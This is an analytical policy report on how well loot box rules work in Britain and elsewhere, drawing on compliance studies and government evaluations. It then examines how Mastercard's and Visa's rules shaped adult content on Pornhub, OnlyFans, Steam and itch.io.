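A loot box is a video game purchase with random contents, which the player sees only after paying. It may look like a treasure chest, a pack of football cards or a prize wheel. In most games, players buy an in-game currency, such as gems or coins, and spend that on the boxes.

In January 2024, 83 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Britain sold loot boxes, including 22 of the 31 that Apple rated suitable for children as young as four (Xiao and Lund, 2025, *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*). Refusing to sell M-rated games to children cost American shops little, but a rule that kept children away from loot boxes would affect most of the highest-grossing iPhone games.

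### Chance, money and the odds

Critics compare loot boxes with gambling because the buyer stakes money on a random prize that may be worth much more or much less than the price. They worry most about children and people who already have gambling problems. In 2022 the British government reviewed the evidence and found that people who buy loot boxes are more likely to suffer gambling-related harm, but it could not tell whether the boxes cause it. People with gambling problems may buy more of them, in which case game companies would still be earning money from people who struggle to stop.

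Loot boxes are not legally gambling in Britain because players cannot cash out what they win, as the minister Baroness Twycross explained in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 15th January 2026* (2026). That distinction is weaker for skins, decorative items that players can trade and use to gamble on outside websites. CMS's *Inside the Skins Gambling Surge* describes a government review that found links between skins gambling and earlier loot box use.

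The most common rule for loot boxes requires sellers to publish the odds. Suppose a box costs £2 and has a 1 percent chance of containing the item a player wants. On average, the player will need 100 boxes, or £200, to get it. Half of buyers will have it after 69 boxes (£138), but about 37 percent (0.99^100) will still lack it after 100 boxes, and about 5 percent will lack it after 300 boxes (£600). Some games limit the loss by guaranteeing the item after a set number of tries.

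A buyer who sees "1 percent" has to work all this out alone, and many games make this harder by publishing odds only for a category of items. If "Legendary" items have a 5 percent chance and the category contains 20 equally likely items, each has a 0.25 percent chance and costs £800 on average. The player also has to convert gems back into pounds.

### China, Belgium and Apple

In December 2016 China's culture ministry ordered game companies to publish the odds of their loot boxes, starting in May 2017. By 2019 Apple and several other platforms had similar rules. Apple could remove a game that broke its rule, much as console makers could refuse a game without a rating.

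Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *What are the odds?*, checked how well Apple's odds-disclosure rule worked in Britain. Of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in mid-2021, 75 had loot boxes of their own. The researchers searched each of these games and its official website more thoroughly than an ordinary player would, but found odds for only 64.0 percent of the 75. Only one game, or 1.3 percent, showed the odds automatically on the purchase page.

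In China, where the law required disclosure, the comparable figure was 95.6 percent. Chinese games also published odds on their websites more often, at 72.5 percent compared with 21.3 percent in Britain. But most of the top Chinese games put the odds where players were unlikely to notice them.

Apple had a reason to tolerate breaches, because it takes a commission of 15 to 30 percent on every sale and so earns more when players overspend. *What are the odds?* calls this a conflict of interest and reports no active enforcement by Apple. Shops also profit from selling M-rated games to children, but the FTC published how often each big chain did so, while Apple faced no regular public test of that kind.

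Belgium went further than China. In 2018 its authorities decided that paid loot boxes were unlicensed gambling under existing law. Yet in mid-2022, according to Xiao and Lund, 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium still sold them. In Britain, where they were legal, 77 of the top 100 had sold them a year earlier.

Some large companies obeyed the ban. Nintendo's *Fire Emblem Heroes* left the Belgian app store, and two Pokémon games never came out there (Theriault, 2026, *Some Pokemon And Nintendo Mobile Games Have Age Rating Raised In Europe*). The ban therefore removed some of the more careful sellers and probably displaced some of their customers to the others, though nobody appears to have measured how many players switched.

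Xiao and Lund blame the Belgian failure on a lack of resources. Gambling regulators are set up to watch casinos and bookmakers, while many games come from small companies abroad. China's better result is probably due in part to its requirement that publishers get a government license before selling a game. Publishers in Belgium needed no such license, so they had less to fear.

### A label that was often missing

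In 2020 the ESRB, the American ratings board, and PEGI, its European counterpart, introduced the label "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)" for games that sell random items. Parents can see from the label that a game has loot boxes before anyone downloads it. The label also applies to ratings that developers get through the IARC questionnaire, which Google Play uses.

*Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023) found that 71 percent of popular games with loot boxes on Google Play did not carry a label disclosing them. Later work also found unlabeled games in the stores of Epic, Nintendo, Sony and Microsoft. The ratings bodies corrected some of these omissions, but only after researchers asked them to.

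IARC relies on developers' own descriptions of their games, so it can correct a rating only after someone notices a mistake. On this evidence, academics were often the ones who noticed.

### Britain gives the industry a chance

Britain became the clearest test because its government asked the industry to regulate loot boxes itself and left open legislating if that failed. A parliamentary committee had wanted the government to treat loot boxes as gambling and ban their sale to children. The government asked for evidence in 2020 and received more than 32,000 responses to a survey of players.

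In July 2022 the UK government decided against a law on loot boxes. The culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, called legislation "premature" because the evidence was still emerging and a law might have unintended consequences. But the government warned that it "will not hesitate to consider legislative change," Esports News UK reported. According to Xiao and Lund, the government also weighed the cost of policing games through the gambling regulator.

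Ukie, the trade body for British video games, published 11 principles on July 18, 2023, and gave companies 12 months to apply them. Under the principles, companies should prevent anyone under 18 from buying a loot box without a parent's permission, tell players about loot boxes before they download a game, and give clear odds. They should also disclose when they use data about a player to influence the boxes. Lewis Silkin's *New UK principles and guidance on loot boxes published* (2023) also lists an expert panel on age assurance, which means any way of establishing a user's age, from a ticked box to an identity check.

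Other principles covered refunds for purchases that parents had not approved, support for research, and public information. Ukie began a three-year, £1 million information campaign, according to Bird & Bird's *Self regulation for loot boxes*. For comparison, Parent Zone's *What's wrong with the Government's announcement on loot boxes* put the British loot box market at £700 million.

Little in the principles was new. Apple already required games to disclose their odds, and the advertising regulator had said in September 2021 that advertisements must disclose loot boxes. The main addition, parental permission for each loot box purchase, was also the one most likely to cost companies money.

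Enforcement was unclear from the start. Ukie said in July 2023 that companies ignoring the principles could face "severe fines" and removal from app stores. By 2025 it described itself as "not a regulator" with "no formal enforcement powers," according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Accusations fly as researcher claims UK loot box regulations are failing*. Both statements could be true if Ukie expected the stores to impose the penalties, but then the code depended on Apple, which had not enforced its own rule on disclosing odds.

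### What a 17-year-old could buy

Xiao and Lund tested three of the principles, on parental permission, notice before download, and odds. They took the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Britain on January 18, 2024, six months before the deadline, and again on July 18, the deadline. They downloaded each game and spent an hour unlocking as many shops and offers as possible. If a game asked the player's age, they answered 17, then tried to buy a loot box or the currency for one.

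The researchers accepted as disclosure any wording on a game's App Store page that a reader could take to mean loot boxes, however hard it was to find. For the odds to count as disclosed, the game had to list them for every type of loot box found in the hour of play. Before collecting data, the researchers decided that compliance of 95 percent or more would be satisfactory and anything below 80 percent inadequate.

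None of the games with loot boxes asked for a parent's explicit consent. Only 23.5 percent disclosed them on the store page, and all of those disclosures were hard to see. Only 8.6 percent gave the odds for every type of box.

The sharp drop from 64.0 percent in 2021 to the last figure doesn't show that companies became less open. The later test was stricter, and a game failed if even one set of odds was missing.

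In the January sample, 35 of the 100 games asked the player's age, and all of them relied on the age the player entered. Eight of the 83 games with loot boxes refused to let a self-declared 17-year-old play. If those refusals counted as compliance, the compliance rate on age would rise from zero to about 10 percent.

Most of the refusals were easy to get around. In *Coin Master*, the player only had to tap a button marked "Confirm." *Toy Blast* let a rejected player enter a new age at once, and *Call of Duty: Mobile* did so after two hours. Only two games, *Bingo Blitz* and *Solitaire Grand Harvest*, kept the first answer after the researchers reinstalled them. *Toy Blast* had a 4+ rating in Apple's store, although it required players to be adults.

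On June 25, 2024, the researchers sent their January results to Apple, Ukie and the government, and asked for stricter enforcement of the existing rules. Months later, every game that had broken those rules was still on sale and still breaking them. This is stronger evidence against the code than the low rates, because the bodies that could act had been given the names, whereas earlier a company might have misunderstood the principles or Ukie might not have known about a breach.

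### Were Ukie's objections fair?

Ukie rejected the study on May 30, 2025, two days after publication, and raised its concerns with the culture department (Figueiredo, 2025, *UK gaming sector pushes back against study criticizing loot box use*). Ukie objected to the narrow sample, the use of a single platform, the neglect of the phone's own parental controls, the tone, and a lack of peer review.

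The complaint about peer review is wrong. The study was a registered report, a format in which reviewers approve the method before researchers collect the data. Dienes (2025) published the review record in April.

The complaint about tone has some merit, although the tone does not affect the count of games. The reviewer, Chris Chambers, endorsed the research but asked the two researchers to drop phrases such as "abysmal" and "feel betrayed," warning that such language might let regulators dismiss the work as advocacy.

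A sample of 100 games from one store is narrow, but its bias probably favors the industry, because researchers had already reported failings in many of these games and some companies had fixed them in response. Less popular games have not had this attention. The choice of platform affects the notices more than the odds and age checks. Apple has its own ratings while Google Play uses IARC's label, but the odds and age checks are inside the games, which should be much the same on both kinds of phone.

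Ukie's best objection is that the study ignored parental controls. Apple's Ask to Buy setting sends a child's purchase to a parent for approval, so a finding that no game asked for consent doesn't mean that every child could buy freely. Ukie raised this point in December 2023, before the study began, so it was not a reaction to the results.

Xiao and Lund gave three reasons why a phone's purchase-approval setting does not satisfy the first principle. First, a parent has to switch the setting on, and a child may be using a parent's own phone. Second, the request shows only that the child wants to buy Green Gems, for example, and the parent isn't told when the child spends the gems on a loot box. Third, phones had this setting years before the principles, so if it were enough, the first principle would have changed nothing. The second reason is the most persuasive, because a parent can use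 the setting to block spending but not to give informed permission for a loot box.

Mobilegamer.biz reported that Ukie also questioned the motives behind the research. Xiao has campaigned for stricter rules and filed complaints with the advertising regulator. The conflict-of-interest statement in Xiao and Lund's manuscript also lists paid consultancy for PUBLIC, the firm the government hired to evaluate the same principles. These are reasons to check the study's interpretations, particularly its call for new laws. They cast less doubt on the counts, because the researchers fixed their method in advance and published all the data.

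Ukie could have protected itself against a biased reading by stating beforehand which results would count as success. In December 2023 Xiao asked both Ukie and the government to do this. Both declined, with Ukie citing the parental controls and the deadline, which had not yet passed. Xiao then asked about notices and odds only, where neither reason applied, and got no reply.

### Advertisements without the notice

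Britain's Advertising Standards Authority treats a game's page in an app store as advertising. Xiao complained about pages that did not mention loot boxes, and the authority upheld the complaints in two rulings, one on a page in Apple's store and one on a page in Google's.

The rulings established the rule but did not make compliance common. In earlier research that Xiao summarized for the Royal Society, more than 90 percent of social media advertisements for games with loot boxes lacked the required notice. The authority mostly rules on one advertisement at a time, while game companies run large numbers of them. Some store pages in the 2024 sample belonged to games that researchers had already named publicly.

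### The government's own evaluation

The government commissioned its own study from PUBLIC, which worked with the University of York between September 2024 and April 2025. The team surveyed 2,331 parents and 2,493 schoolchildren aged 11 to 17, and played 20 popular phone and computer games for two hours each. The government received the report in December 2025 and published it on December 4, 2026.

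A survey found that 45 percent of children had spent money on loot boxes or in-game currency, which can also buy other things. The survey used a convenience sample of schools, which may not represent the country. DCMS's announcement, *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026), overstates the finding by saying that 45 percent of children had spent money on loot boxes. Indie Tooling's *UK tells games industry to tighten loot box protections for kids* (2026) gives both qualifications. Of the children who had spent money, 78 percent had used their own.

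About 84 percent of parents surveyed knew of some form of adult approval for purchases, which supports Ukie's claim in the dispute over Ask to Buy that parents have the tools. But about a third had never heard of loot boxes or the currencies that buy them. Such a parent could approve a purchase of gems every week without knowing that the child was using them to buy loot boxes. PUBLIC's *Lootboxes* (2026) found that far fewer parents reported their children buying such items than the children's own answers implied.

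Eight of the phone games that the team played had paid loot boxes. Only two gave odds for every box the team found, and most games gave odds by category. The team found no way to request a refund inside five of the games. Apple's store carried a warning about random items for four of the games, and Google's did for six.

Eight games are too few for a precise rate, but the results are consistent with the larger study on odds. The evaluation is not a fully independent check, since Xiao advised PUBLIC on it. Still, the government accepted its main conclusion and said that the protections had "not been fully effective."

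Ministers responded with another plan for the industry to carry out. It calls for better age assurance, more awareness of the risks, clearer information, and duties to monitor and report progress. The government wants parents to understand loot boxes before allowing them, which is closer to Xiao and Lund's interpretation of consent than to Ukie's. Ukie agreed to lead the work, and its chief executive, Nick Poole, said parental controls, spending limits and ratings were already helping parents.

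*UK Loot Box Plan* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the plan is due in late January 2027 and that the government will consider a law if progress is slow. The government made almost the same threat in 2022. Ministers had never said what level of compliance would be too low, and after a poor result they asked the same trade body to try again. Game companies had little reason to expect a law and so, according to the theory of Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, little reason to restrain themselves. The reporting duties might change this if they come with a target.

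### Ratings and laws outside the British code

PEGI acted faster than the British government. Since June 2026 it has rated most new games with paid random items 16 or higher, and in October it began raising the ratings of games already available to download. VGC's *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16* (2026) lists EA Sports FC and several Pokémon games among the first to change. Germany's ratings board had made similar changes in 2023, after the country amended its youth protection law.

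The higher age rating affects a company's business more than a line of text does, because a football game for children now carries the same rating as a fairly violent one. Publishers can avoid it by removing loot boxes. But no cashier can refuse a free download, so the effect there depends on the age set on a child's account and on parents paying attention. Apple's store is outside the industry-standard ratings, which was one of Ukie's reasons for objecting to Xiao and Lund's study, so the change may do less on iPhones.

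Australia has rated new games with paid random items at least M since September 2024. An M rating means a game is not recommended for children under 15, but it does not prevent a sale.

In the United States, the FTC has acted against a single company. In January 2025 the publisher of *Genshin Impact* agreed to pay $20 million to settle charges that it had misled players, including children, about the odds and cost of rare prizes. It also agreed not to sell loot boxes to players under 16 without a parent's consent, and to let customers buy the boxes directly with real money. Direct purchase addresses the problem of the gems, which Ukie's principles did not. The settlement binds only this publisher, though others can take it as a warning.

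Brazil passed a child protection law in September 2025 that bans loot boxes in games aimed at minors or likely to attract them. By June 2026, *Pokémon Go* could not sell its egg incubators there, according to Theriault. The incubators hatch eggs with random contents. One large company's compliance doesn't show that the ban works, since some large companies also complied in Belgium.

The European Commission proposed its Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. It would stop games from selling loot boxes, or items that help a player win, to anyone under 18, and would require games to show what their currencies cost in real money. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree on a text, and Petrov (2026), in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*, expects a dispute over which games count as aimed at minors. According to CriticalPixel's *EU Draft Would Switch Off Loot Boxes for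 Minors* (2026), a leaked draft also required every game with paid random rewards to publish its odds. The draft also let players of any age switch loot boxes off, according to Mobilegamer.biz.

Norway may change its definition of gambling to cover loot boxes. Its gambling regulator suggested three ways of doing so in October 2026, at the request of parliament and the culture ministry (Wagner 2026, *Norwegian Gaming and Foundation Authority Proposes Ways To Classify Lootboxes as Gambling*). Belgium's ban also relied on a gambling regulator and was poorly enforced, which suggests that Norway would need to pay for inspectors who understand games.

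### The four tests

On paper, the British principles have wide coverage because they apply to the main app stores and consoles, which carry the popular games where loot boxes are concentrated. The principles do not cover Android games from some other stores, such as Samsung's and Huawei's.

Compliance is the worst of any code examined so far, and the evidence for this is good. The big American chains eventually refused most children who tried to buy M-rated games, but the same industry made almost no progress on loot boxes in the first year of its code, and the evaluation that ended in April 2025 found little improvement. Cost probably explains much of the difference, because asking for consent at each loot box purchase would interrupt the main way many of the top games make money.

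Durability is harder to judge, because companies lose nothing by keeping a rule they do not follow. The principles have survived a change of government and a critical evaluation, but they have not yet forced any large company to choose between obeying and losing money. The 16 rating may be the first measure to do that. If publishers remove loot boxes to regain a lower rating, or press PEGI to relax the rule, the outcome will be better evidence of durability than the three years since 2023.

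Nobody knows whether the code reduced children's spending, because the government had no earlier survey to compare its results with. Companies hold the sales records and could have tested whether publishing the odds leads players to buy fewer boxes, but Xiao and Lund found that nobody had measured this since the rules began.

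## Card networks as rule-makers for sexual content, 2020 to 2026

Visa and Mastercard run the networks that carry card payments between customers' banks and sellers' banks. In December 2020 both blocked their cards on Pornhub, the best-known free pornography site, and within days it took down most of its videos. In 2021 Mastercard wrote detailed rules for every adult site that accepts its cards. In July 2025 two online game stores removed or hid adult games after payment companies objected.

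Card networks write these rules, decide who has broken them and set the fines. The rules are not an industry code, because the sellers who must follow them did not write them. The networks act as gatekeepers, like the wholesalers who kept unapproved comic books off newsstands, but those wholesalers enforced a code that publishers had drafted.

### How a rule travels down the chain

When a customer pays an adult site by card, the site (the merchant) passes the card number to a payment processor such as Stripe, which handles the technical work. The processor sends the payment request to the acquirer, the bank that collects card payments for the merchant. The acquirer sends it through the card network to the bank that issued the customer's card, and that bank approves or refuses it. Some companies act as both processor and acquirer.

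Mastercard licenses the acquiring bank, the bank or a processor signs up the site, and the site sets terms for the performers who upload videos. Mastercard needs no contract with the site because its rulebook (Mastercard, 2025) makes the bank responsible for the conduct of all its merchants. If a site breaks a rule, Mastercard fines the bank, which can then drop the site.

Rule 5.12.7 is the broadest of these rules. It bans illegal sales and any sale that Mastercard, "in the sole discretion of the Corporation," thinks may damage its goodwill or reflect badly on its brand. The ban covers images that are "patently offensive" and lack "serious artistic value," such as those of nonconsensual sex, the sexual exploitation of minors or bestiality. It also covers any other material that Mastercard considers unacceptable.

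A breach can cost the bank $200,000 for each merchant. If the bank can prove that the breach began less than 80 days before Mastercard's notice, the fine may instead be $2,500 a day, which would reach $200,000 on day 80. A bank that earned 1 percent on a site's sales would need $20 million in sales to cover one full fine.

Under Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025), a complaint from the police, an industry group, a cardholder or another interested party can start an investigation. The acquirer, the bank that handles the site's card payments, normally has five business days to send its explanation, the site's contract and a plan for fixing the problem. If the offending activity stopped within two business days, Mastercard may cut the fine by 75 percent for a bank that was already paying an approved company to monitor the site, or by 25 percent for one that was not. A slower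 bank gets no reduction.

These terms reward a bank for getting doubtful material taken down before Mastercard decides whether the material broke a rule. Mastercard can also put a site on a warning list that banks consult before accepting a new merchant. The site cannot appeal under the rules. Only the bank can ask for a review of the fine, and a Mastercard official conducts it.

### Ten days in December 2020

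Pornhub grew by letting almost anyone upload videos. In September 2020 a campaign called TraffickingHub, helped by Exodus Cry, a group that wants to end the sex industry, gathered two million signatures on a petition to close the site, according to 404 Media's *The Anti-Porn Crusade That Censored Steam and Itch.io Started 30 Years Ago*. On December 4 the New York Times columnist Nicholas Kristof wrote about people whose childhood abuse had appeared on Pornhub, sometimes repeatedly after they had got a video removed. The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman texted Mastercard's chief executive about the issue.

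On December 8, 2020, Pornhub barred uploads from unverified users. Two days later Mastercard withdrew, saying it had found unlawful content on the site, and Visa suspended payments while it investigated. Discover, a smaller network, also withdrew. On December 14 Pornhub suspended all existing videos from unverified uploaders, which cut its library from more than 13 million videos to about 3 million.

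Pornhub had begun to change its rules before the card networks withdrew, so the networks were not solely responsible for its reforms. But it did not remove its old unverified videos, which made up most of its library, until the networks withdrew. The industry's own trade bodies had never achieved anything on that scale.

The deletion was also crude because Pornhub sorted videos by whether it had verified the uploader, which does not show whether everyone in them was an adult who had agreed to appear. The roughly 10 million deleted videos included both recordings of crimes and lawful material, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of either share.

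Pornhub stayed open after losing the card networks because most visitors paid nothing and advertisers supported the site. The advertising business could still take card payments until August 2022, when a court ruling against Visa changed the networks' view of the risk.

### Mastercard's rules for adult sites

Mastercard announced new requirements for adult sites in April 2021, and they took effect on October 15. In *Protecting our network, protecting you*, Verdeschi (2021) explained that anyone with a smartphone and Wi-Fi could now upload sexual content, and that Mastercard wanted "clear, unambiguous and documented consent." The rules cover subscription sites, streaming, images and DVDs ordered online.

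An acquirer must register each adult site with Mastercard, for $500 a year, and certify that the site meets the requirements. The table compares these requirements with Section 2257, the federal age-records law for adult films.

| | Section 2257 | Mastercard's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Producers, and companies that republish scenes or manage a site's sexual content | Sites that sell sexual content by card, with their banks answerable for them |
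| Age and identity | The producer checks and copies each performer's photo ID | The uploader checks everyone shown, and the site checks the uploader's government ID |
| Consent | No requirement | Written consent from everyone shown to appear, to publication and, if the site offers it, to downloading |
| Review before publication | No requirement | Review of every upload, and real-time monitoring of live video |
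| Complaints | No requirement | A decision within seven business days, and immediate removal of illegal content |
| Requests from people shown | No requirement | Removal unless the site can establish valid consent |
| Descriptions | A notice on each copy giving the location of the records | No marketing or search terms that suggest child abuse or nonconsensual acts |
| Outside checks | FBI inspections, in 2006 and 2007 only | Monthly reports to the bank, and a temporary login for Mastercard on request |
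| Penalty | Up to five years in prison for a first offense | Fines on the bank, and loss of card payments |

The consent requirement is the biggest change. Age records do not help a woman whose former partner uploads a private video of the two of them, because they only prove that she was an adult. Under Mastercard's rules, he must hold her written consent, and she can ask the site to remove the video. The site must remove it if it cannot establish that she consented. If she says her consent was legally void and the site disagrees, a neutral body decides at the site's expense.

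Identity checks are weaker for the people in a video than for the uploader. The site must confirm that the uploader's government ID is genuine and belongs to them. But it can let the uploader check everyone else in the video, provided the uploader can produce the documents on request. A dishonest uploader could forge a partner's consent, though the site would know the uploader's identity.

Because the Constitution limits governments and not private companies, Mastercard can make demands that courts have limited when the government makes them, as in the long lawsuit over Section 2257. It can require a site to provide a 60-year-old performer's ID and a password to the members' pages. A site that objects can stop taking Mastercard, but few could survive that.

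Mastercard's rules for adult sites do not require them to check customers' ages. Mastercard is stricter with online gambling in the United States, where a casino's bank must supply a certificate from an independent body confirming that the casino checks players' ages effectively. Laws later required pornography sites to check ages.

Visa seems to have followed Mastercard with very similar rules for user-uploaded adult content, according to Melon Farmers (2023), a British site that opposes censorship. A platform that met Mastercard's rules would have had little more to do to meet Visa's.

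### OnlyFans announces a ban and drops it

OnlyFans, a subscription site where creators sell photos and videos to their followers, became famous for sexual material. In August 2021, two months before Mastercard's rules took effect, it announced that it would ban sexually explicit content from October 1. Creators protested, and OnlyFans reversed the decision within a week.

The American Civil Liberties Union's *MasterCard Inc. Complaint* (2023), which asked the FTC to investigate Mastercard, attributes the episode to Mastercard's rules. Tim Stokely, the founder of OnlyFans, gave a different account at the time. He blamed banks for refusing to handle the company's money and said the site already met Mastercard's new requirements. OnlyFans had good reason not to quarrel with Mastercard, so his account is not conclusive, but nobody has shown that it was wrong.

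If Stokely was right, the incident shows more about the chain of contracts between banks and creators than about the 2021 rules. A bank can turn away a customer it finds embarrassing without a network rule or an explanation, and a creator three contracts away will learn of it from an announcement. One creator told a researcher that half of her subscribers left after this announcement, and that many still did not trust the site after it reversed the decision.

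### Steam and itch.io

Until 2025 the networks' rules for sexual content mostly affected sites that sold pornography. Steam, the dominant online store for computer games, sold sex games alongside other games, and since 2018 its owner, Valve, had tried to carry any game that was legal to distribute. In April 2025 users, journalists and British lawmakers protested against one of the sex games, *No Mercy*, because of its themes of rape and incest, and the developers withdrew it.

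On July 11, Collective Shout, a campaign group that opposes the sexualization of women and girls in popular culture, published an open letter to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Discover and two other payment companies. It asked them to stop processing payments for game stores that hosted games about rape, incest and child sexual abuse. The group said it had found almost 500 games tagged with rape or incest on Steam, and that Steam had not responded to the group.

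That number is doubtful. Steam's players write the tags, sometimes as a joke, and Collective Shout did not answer when 404 Media asked whether anyone there had played the games to check. Ted Litchfield of PC Gamer searched the records of games removed from Steam after July 15 and got 456 results, but many games appeared twice, and the results included demos, add-ons and unrelated titles. The complaint did have some basis, since most of the removed games that 404 Media's reporter saw had themes like those of *No Mercy*.

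By July 15 Steam had changed its guidelines to bar content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks, banks or internet providers, "in particular, certain kinds of adult only content." In 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games*, a Valve spokesperson said that losing a payment method would stop customers from buying other games too. Valve began removing games and offered their developers credit toward another release. Valve did not answer when the reporter asked where developers could read the payment companies' rules.

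Itch.io, a smaller store that many independent developers use, went further on July 23 and removed every game marked as adult from its search results, including free ones. By August 1 it was restoring the free games. Its founder, Leaf Corcoran, said paid games would return slowly while he talked to payment companies.

Mastercard responded to the outcry that day, saying it had "not evaluated any game or required restrictions of any activity" on game sites and adding, "we allow all lawful purchases on our network." GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025) also included Valve's reply. Valve said that Mastercard had declined to speak to it directly and had spoken to the processors and their banks. According to Valve, the processors had rejected its policy of selling whatever was legal, citing Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's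 brand.

Stripe, which served itch.io, told Corcoran that it could not support sexually explicit content because of its banking partners, even though the card networks generally accepted such content from registered merchants, according to GamingOnLinux's *itch.io to reindex free adult content* (2025).

All three accounts can be true. If a bank faces a fine for misjudging what Mastercard will dislike, Mastercard does not have to evaluate a game or order its removal. The bank warns the processor, the processor warns the store, and each can truthfully say that somebody else set the limit. The statement about lawful purchases is harder to defend. Rule 5.12.7 bans brand-damaging sales as well as illegal ones, so a lawful purchase can still break it.

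The rule predates the campaign, since Mastercard's security manual of February 2025 already listed it among those that investigators enforce. Its wording resembles the American legal test for obscenity, which also depends on whether a work is patently offensive and lacks serious value. But the legal test protects work with literary, artistic, political or scientific value, and a jury applies it to the whole work, whereas Mastercard mentions only artistic value and judges the matter itself. The rule also does not distinguish a recording of a real assault from a drawing of an imaginary one, so a policy that Mastercard defends as protecting real victims came to affect games.

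Payment processors had already forced Civitai and Tensor.Art, two sites where people share AI models, to remove certain adult content, 404 Media reported. Companion chatbots that charge subscriptions by card also depend on payment processors and card networks.

### What happened to creators

The main study of the 2021 rules' effects is Valerie Webber's survey of 105 online creators, which the ACLU's complaint to the FTC summarizes. Ninety percent reported at least one harmful effect, such as a closed or flagged account, an interrupted payment or a delay while a site reviewed their work. More than half had payments interrupted. By February 2022, sales had fallen for 75 percent, and more than half of that group had lost at least half their monthly income. About 78 percent said the change had affected their ability to make ends meet.

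The survey supports the claim that many creators suffered, but not a precise estimate of how much the rules cost them. It had no comparison group, and creators hurt by the rules were probably more likely to respond. The OnlyFans announcement came in the same months and separately drove away customers. The survey also relies on creators' own explanations of why their sales fell, and they cannot easily tell whether a new card rule or an overcautious bank was responsible.

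Changes at the sites are better evidence because outsiders could see them. The clip-selling sites Clips4Sale and iWantClips removed many older videos while reviewing them, although the rules formally covered only material uploaded after October 15, 2021. AVN Stars and GayVN Stars stopped charging for content about two months after the rules took effect and soon afterward announced they would close. The fee for registering with Mastercard is trivial, but the cost of reviewing every upload is not, so the rules favored large sites.

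Many sites turned to software to screen content. iWantClips told creators that its system was flagging knife blocks, packs of cards and the "loser" hand sign as weapons. The system also flagged mirrors and changes of clothes as extra performers without ID. Creators of fetish and role-play videos lost the most, since software cannot tell acted violence from real violence. One creator in Webber's survey had to remove almost 60 percent of her work, nearly everything except solo scenes.

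The ACLU blames Mastercard for some changes that had other causes. It cites Pornhub's use of facial recognition as a response to the 2021 policy, but Pornhub announced the technology that February, two months before Mastercard announced the policy. It also describes Mastercard's access to sites as a "God mode" account, but under the 2025 manual, Mastercard can ask the bank for a login that lasts up to seven days. The ACLU concedes in its complaint that nobody outside the company knew whether Mastercard had ever punished a platform under the new rules. Many of the removals may have been the sites' own precautions.

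Other surveys found that financial companies were refusing sex workers regardless of the 2021 rules. In a 2023 survey by the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, more than 60 percent of respondents reported losing a bank account or payment service. Such losses make it harder for a creator who breaks a card rule to find another way to be paid.

No one appears to have measured how much transgender and queer developers lost on the game stores, so the only evidence is individual accounts. Boarlord, who makes text adventures with sexual themes, told 404 Media that many of these developers lived on their itch.io earnings or used them to top up their income.

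### Speed and reach against accountability

The argument for letting card networks make these rules is partly that other measures had failed. Lawmakers had banned child pornography decades earlier, and images of abuse still appeared on Pornhub. The site's unverified videos were gone ten days after Kristof's column. A network's rules also apply in almost every country at once. The Age Verification Providers Association, whose members sell age checks and so stood to gain, wrote in *Mastercard Specialty Merchant Requirements drive Age Verification* that a multinational company can have far more power than almost any government. It expected the rules to reach dating sites and social media too. An anti-pornography campaigner quoted by the ACLU also called the policy "so much more powerful" than an American law.

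A person who finds a private video of herself on a site that takes Mastercard can now also demand that the site prove she consented, without hiring a lawyer or finding the uploader. The ACLU suggests a less intrusive alternative, the matching software that Meta uses to catch known images of child abuse. Matching works well for pictures already in a database, but it cannot recognize new recordings or videos of adults who never agreed to their release. Consent records can identify both, at least when the uploader is honest or afraid of being identified.

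Critics object that the rules do not specify what they forbid. Mastercard bans illegal content without saying which country's law applies, as well as content that merely gives the impression of illegality. There is no list of forbidden scenes for creators to consult. Developers on Steam face an even vaguer standard, since Valve's guideline refers them to rules that Valve would not show them.

The amount of video to review makes careful judgment unlikely. The ACLU's *How Mastercard's New Policy Violates Sex Workers' Rights* uses the example of OnlyFans, which has a million creators. If each uploaded one video on the same day and the average video lasted five minutes, reviewers would have to watch about 83,000 hours of video, which would take more than 10,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Most creators do not post a video every day, but even a tenth of that amount would push a site toward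 software that cannot recognize acting.

The rules let people who appear in a video have it removed, but they give the maker of a lawful video no way to restore it and no independent appeal. By contrast, a filmmaker in the 1930s could challenge a state censor's rejection in court. Mastercard has a financial interest in the identity checks it requires because it sells an identity service. It has published no evidence that its rules reduced illegal content.

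The ACLU also thinks the rules could make abuse worse by pushing creators onto less careful sites or into meeting clients in person. It points to the effects of a 2018 federal law that made websites liable for promoting prostitution. Afterward, some sex workers told researchers they were worse off and more exposed to exploitation. Closing an advertising site is more drastic than requiring consent forms, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

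On balance, the case for the consent and complaint rules is strong, because they are specific, sites can comply with them, and they address a harm that Section 2257 does not address. The case for Rule 5.12.7 is much weaker, because it restricts lawful fiction to protect a company's reputation and leaves banks to guess how far to go. The campaign against game stores showed how an outside group can exploit that uncertainty. Collective Shout only needed to make the payment companies worry that a game might break a rule, without proving that any particular game did.

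### Fair banking and lawsuits pull in opposite directions

Payment companies face legal risk for serving adult businesses. A woman sued Visa and Pornhub's parent company, MindGeek, in California, alleging that MindGeek had profited from a sexual video of her as a child. On July 29, 2022, a federal judge refused to dismiss her claim that Visa had conspired with MindGeek to profit from sex trafficking, but he did not decide whether Visa was liable. Within ten days, Visa and Mastercard suspended card payments for MindGeek's advertising business.

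The ruling meant that card companies might have to pay damages for a website's crimes, which they had until then been able to treat as a threat to their reputation. The idea that payment companies can be liable has since spread to gambling. *Payment processors targeted in Florida gambling lawsuit* (Lucy, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a Florida casino case named five payment companies as defendants and could set a precedent for firms that work with prediction markets. A ruling against the five companies would give processors another reason to avoid any trade whose legality is in doubt.

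The opposite pressure comes from complaints about debanking, in which a bank or payment company refuses lawful customers because of who they are or what they believe. In January 2021 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises the largest American banks, finished a rule that would have required those banks to offer fair access to their services. The next administration shelved it before it took effect.

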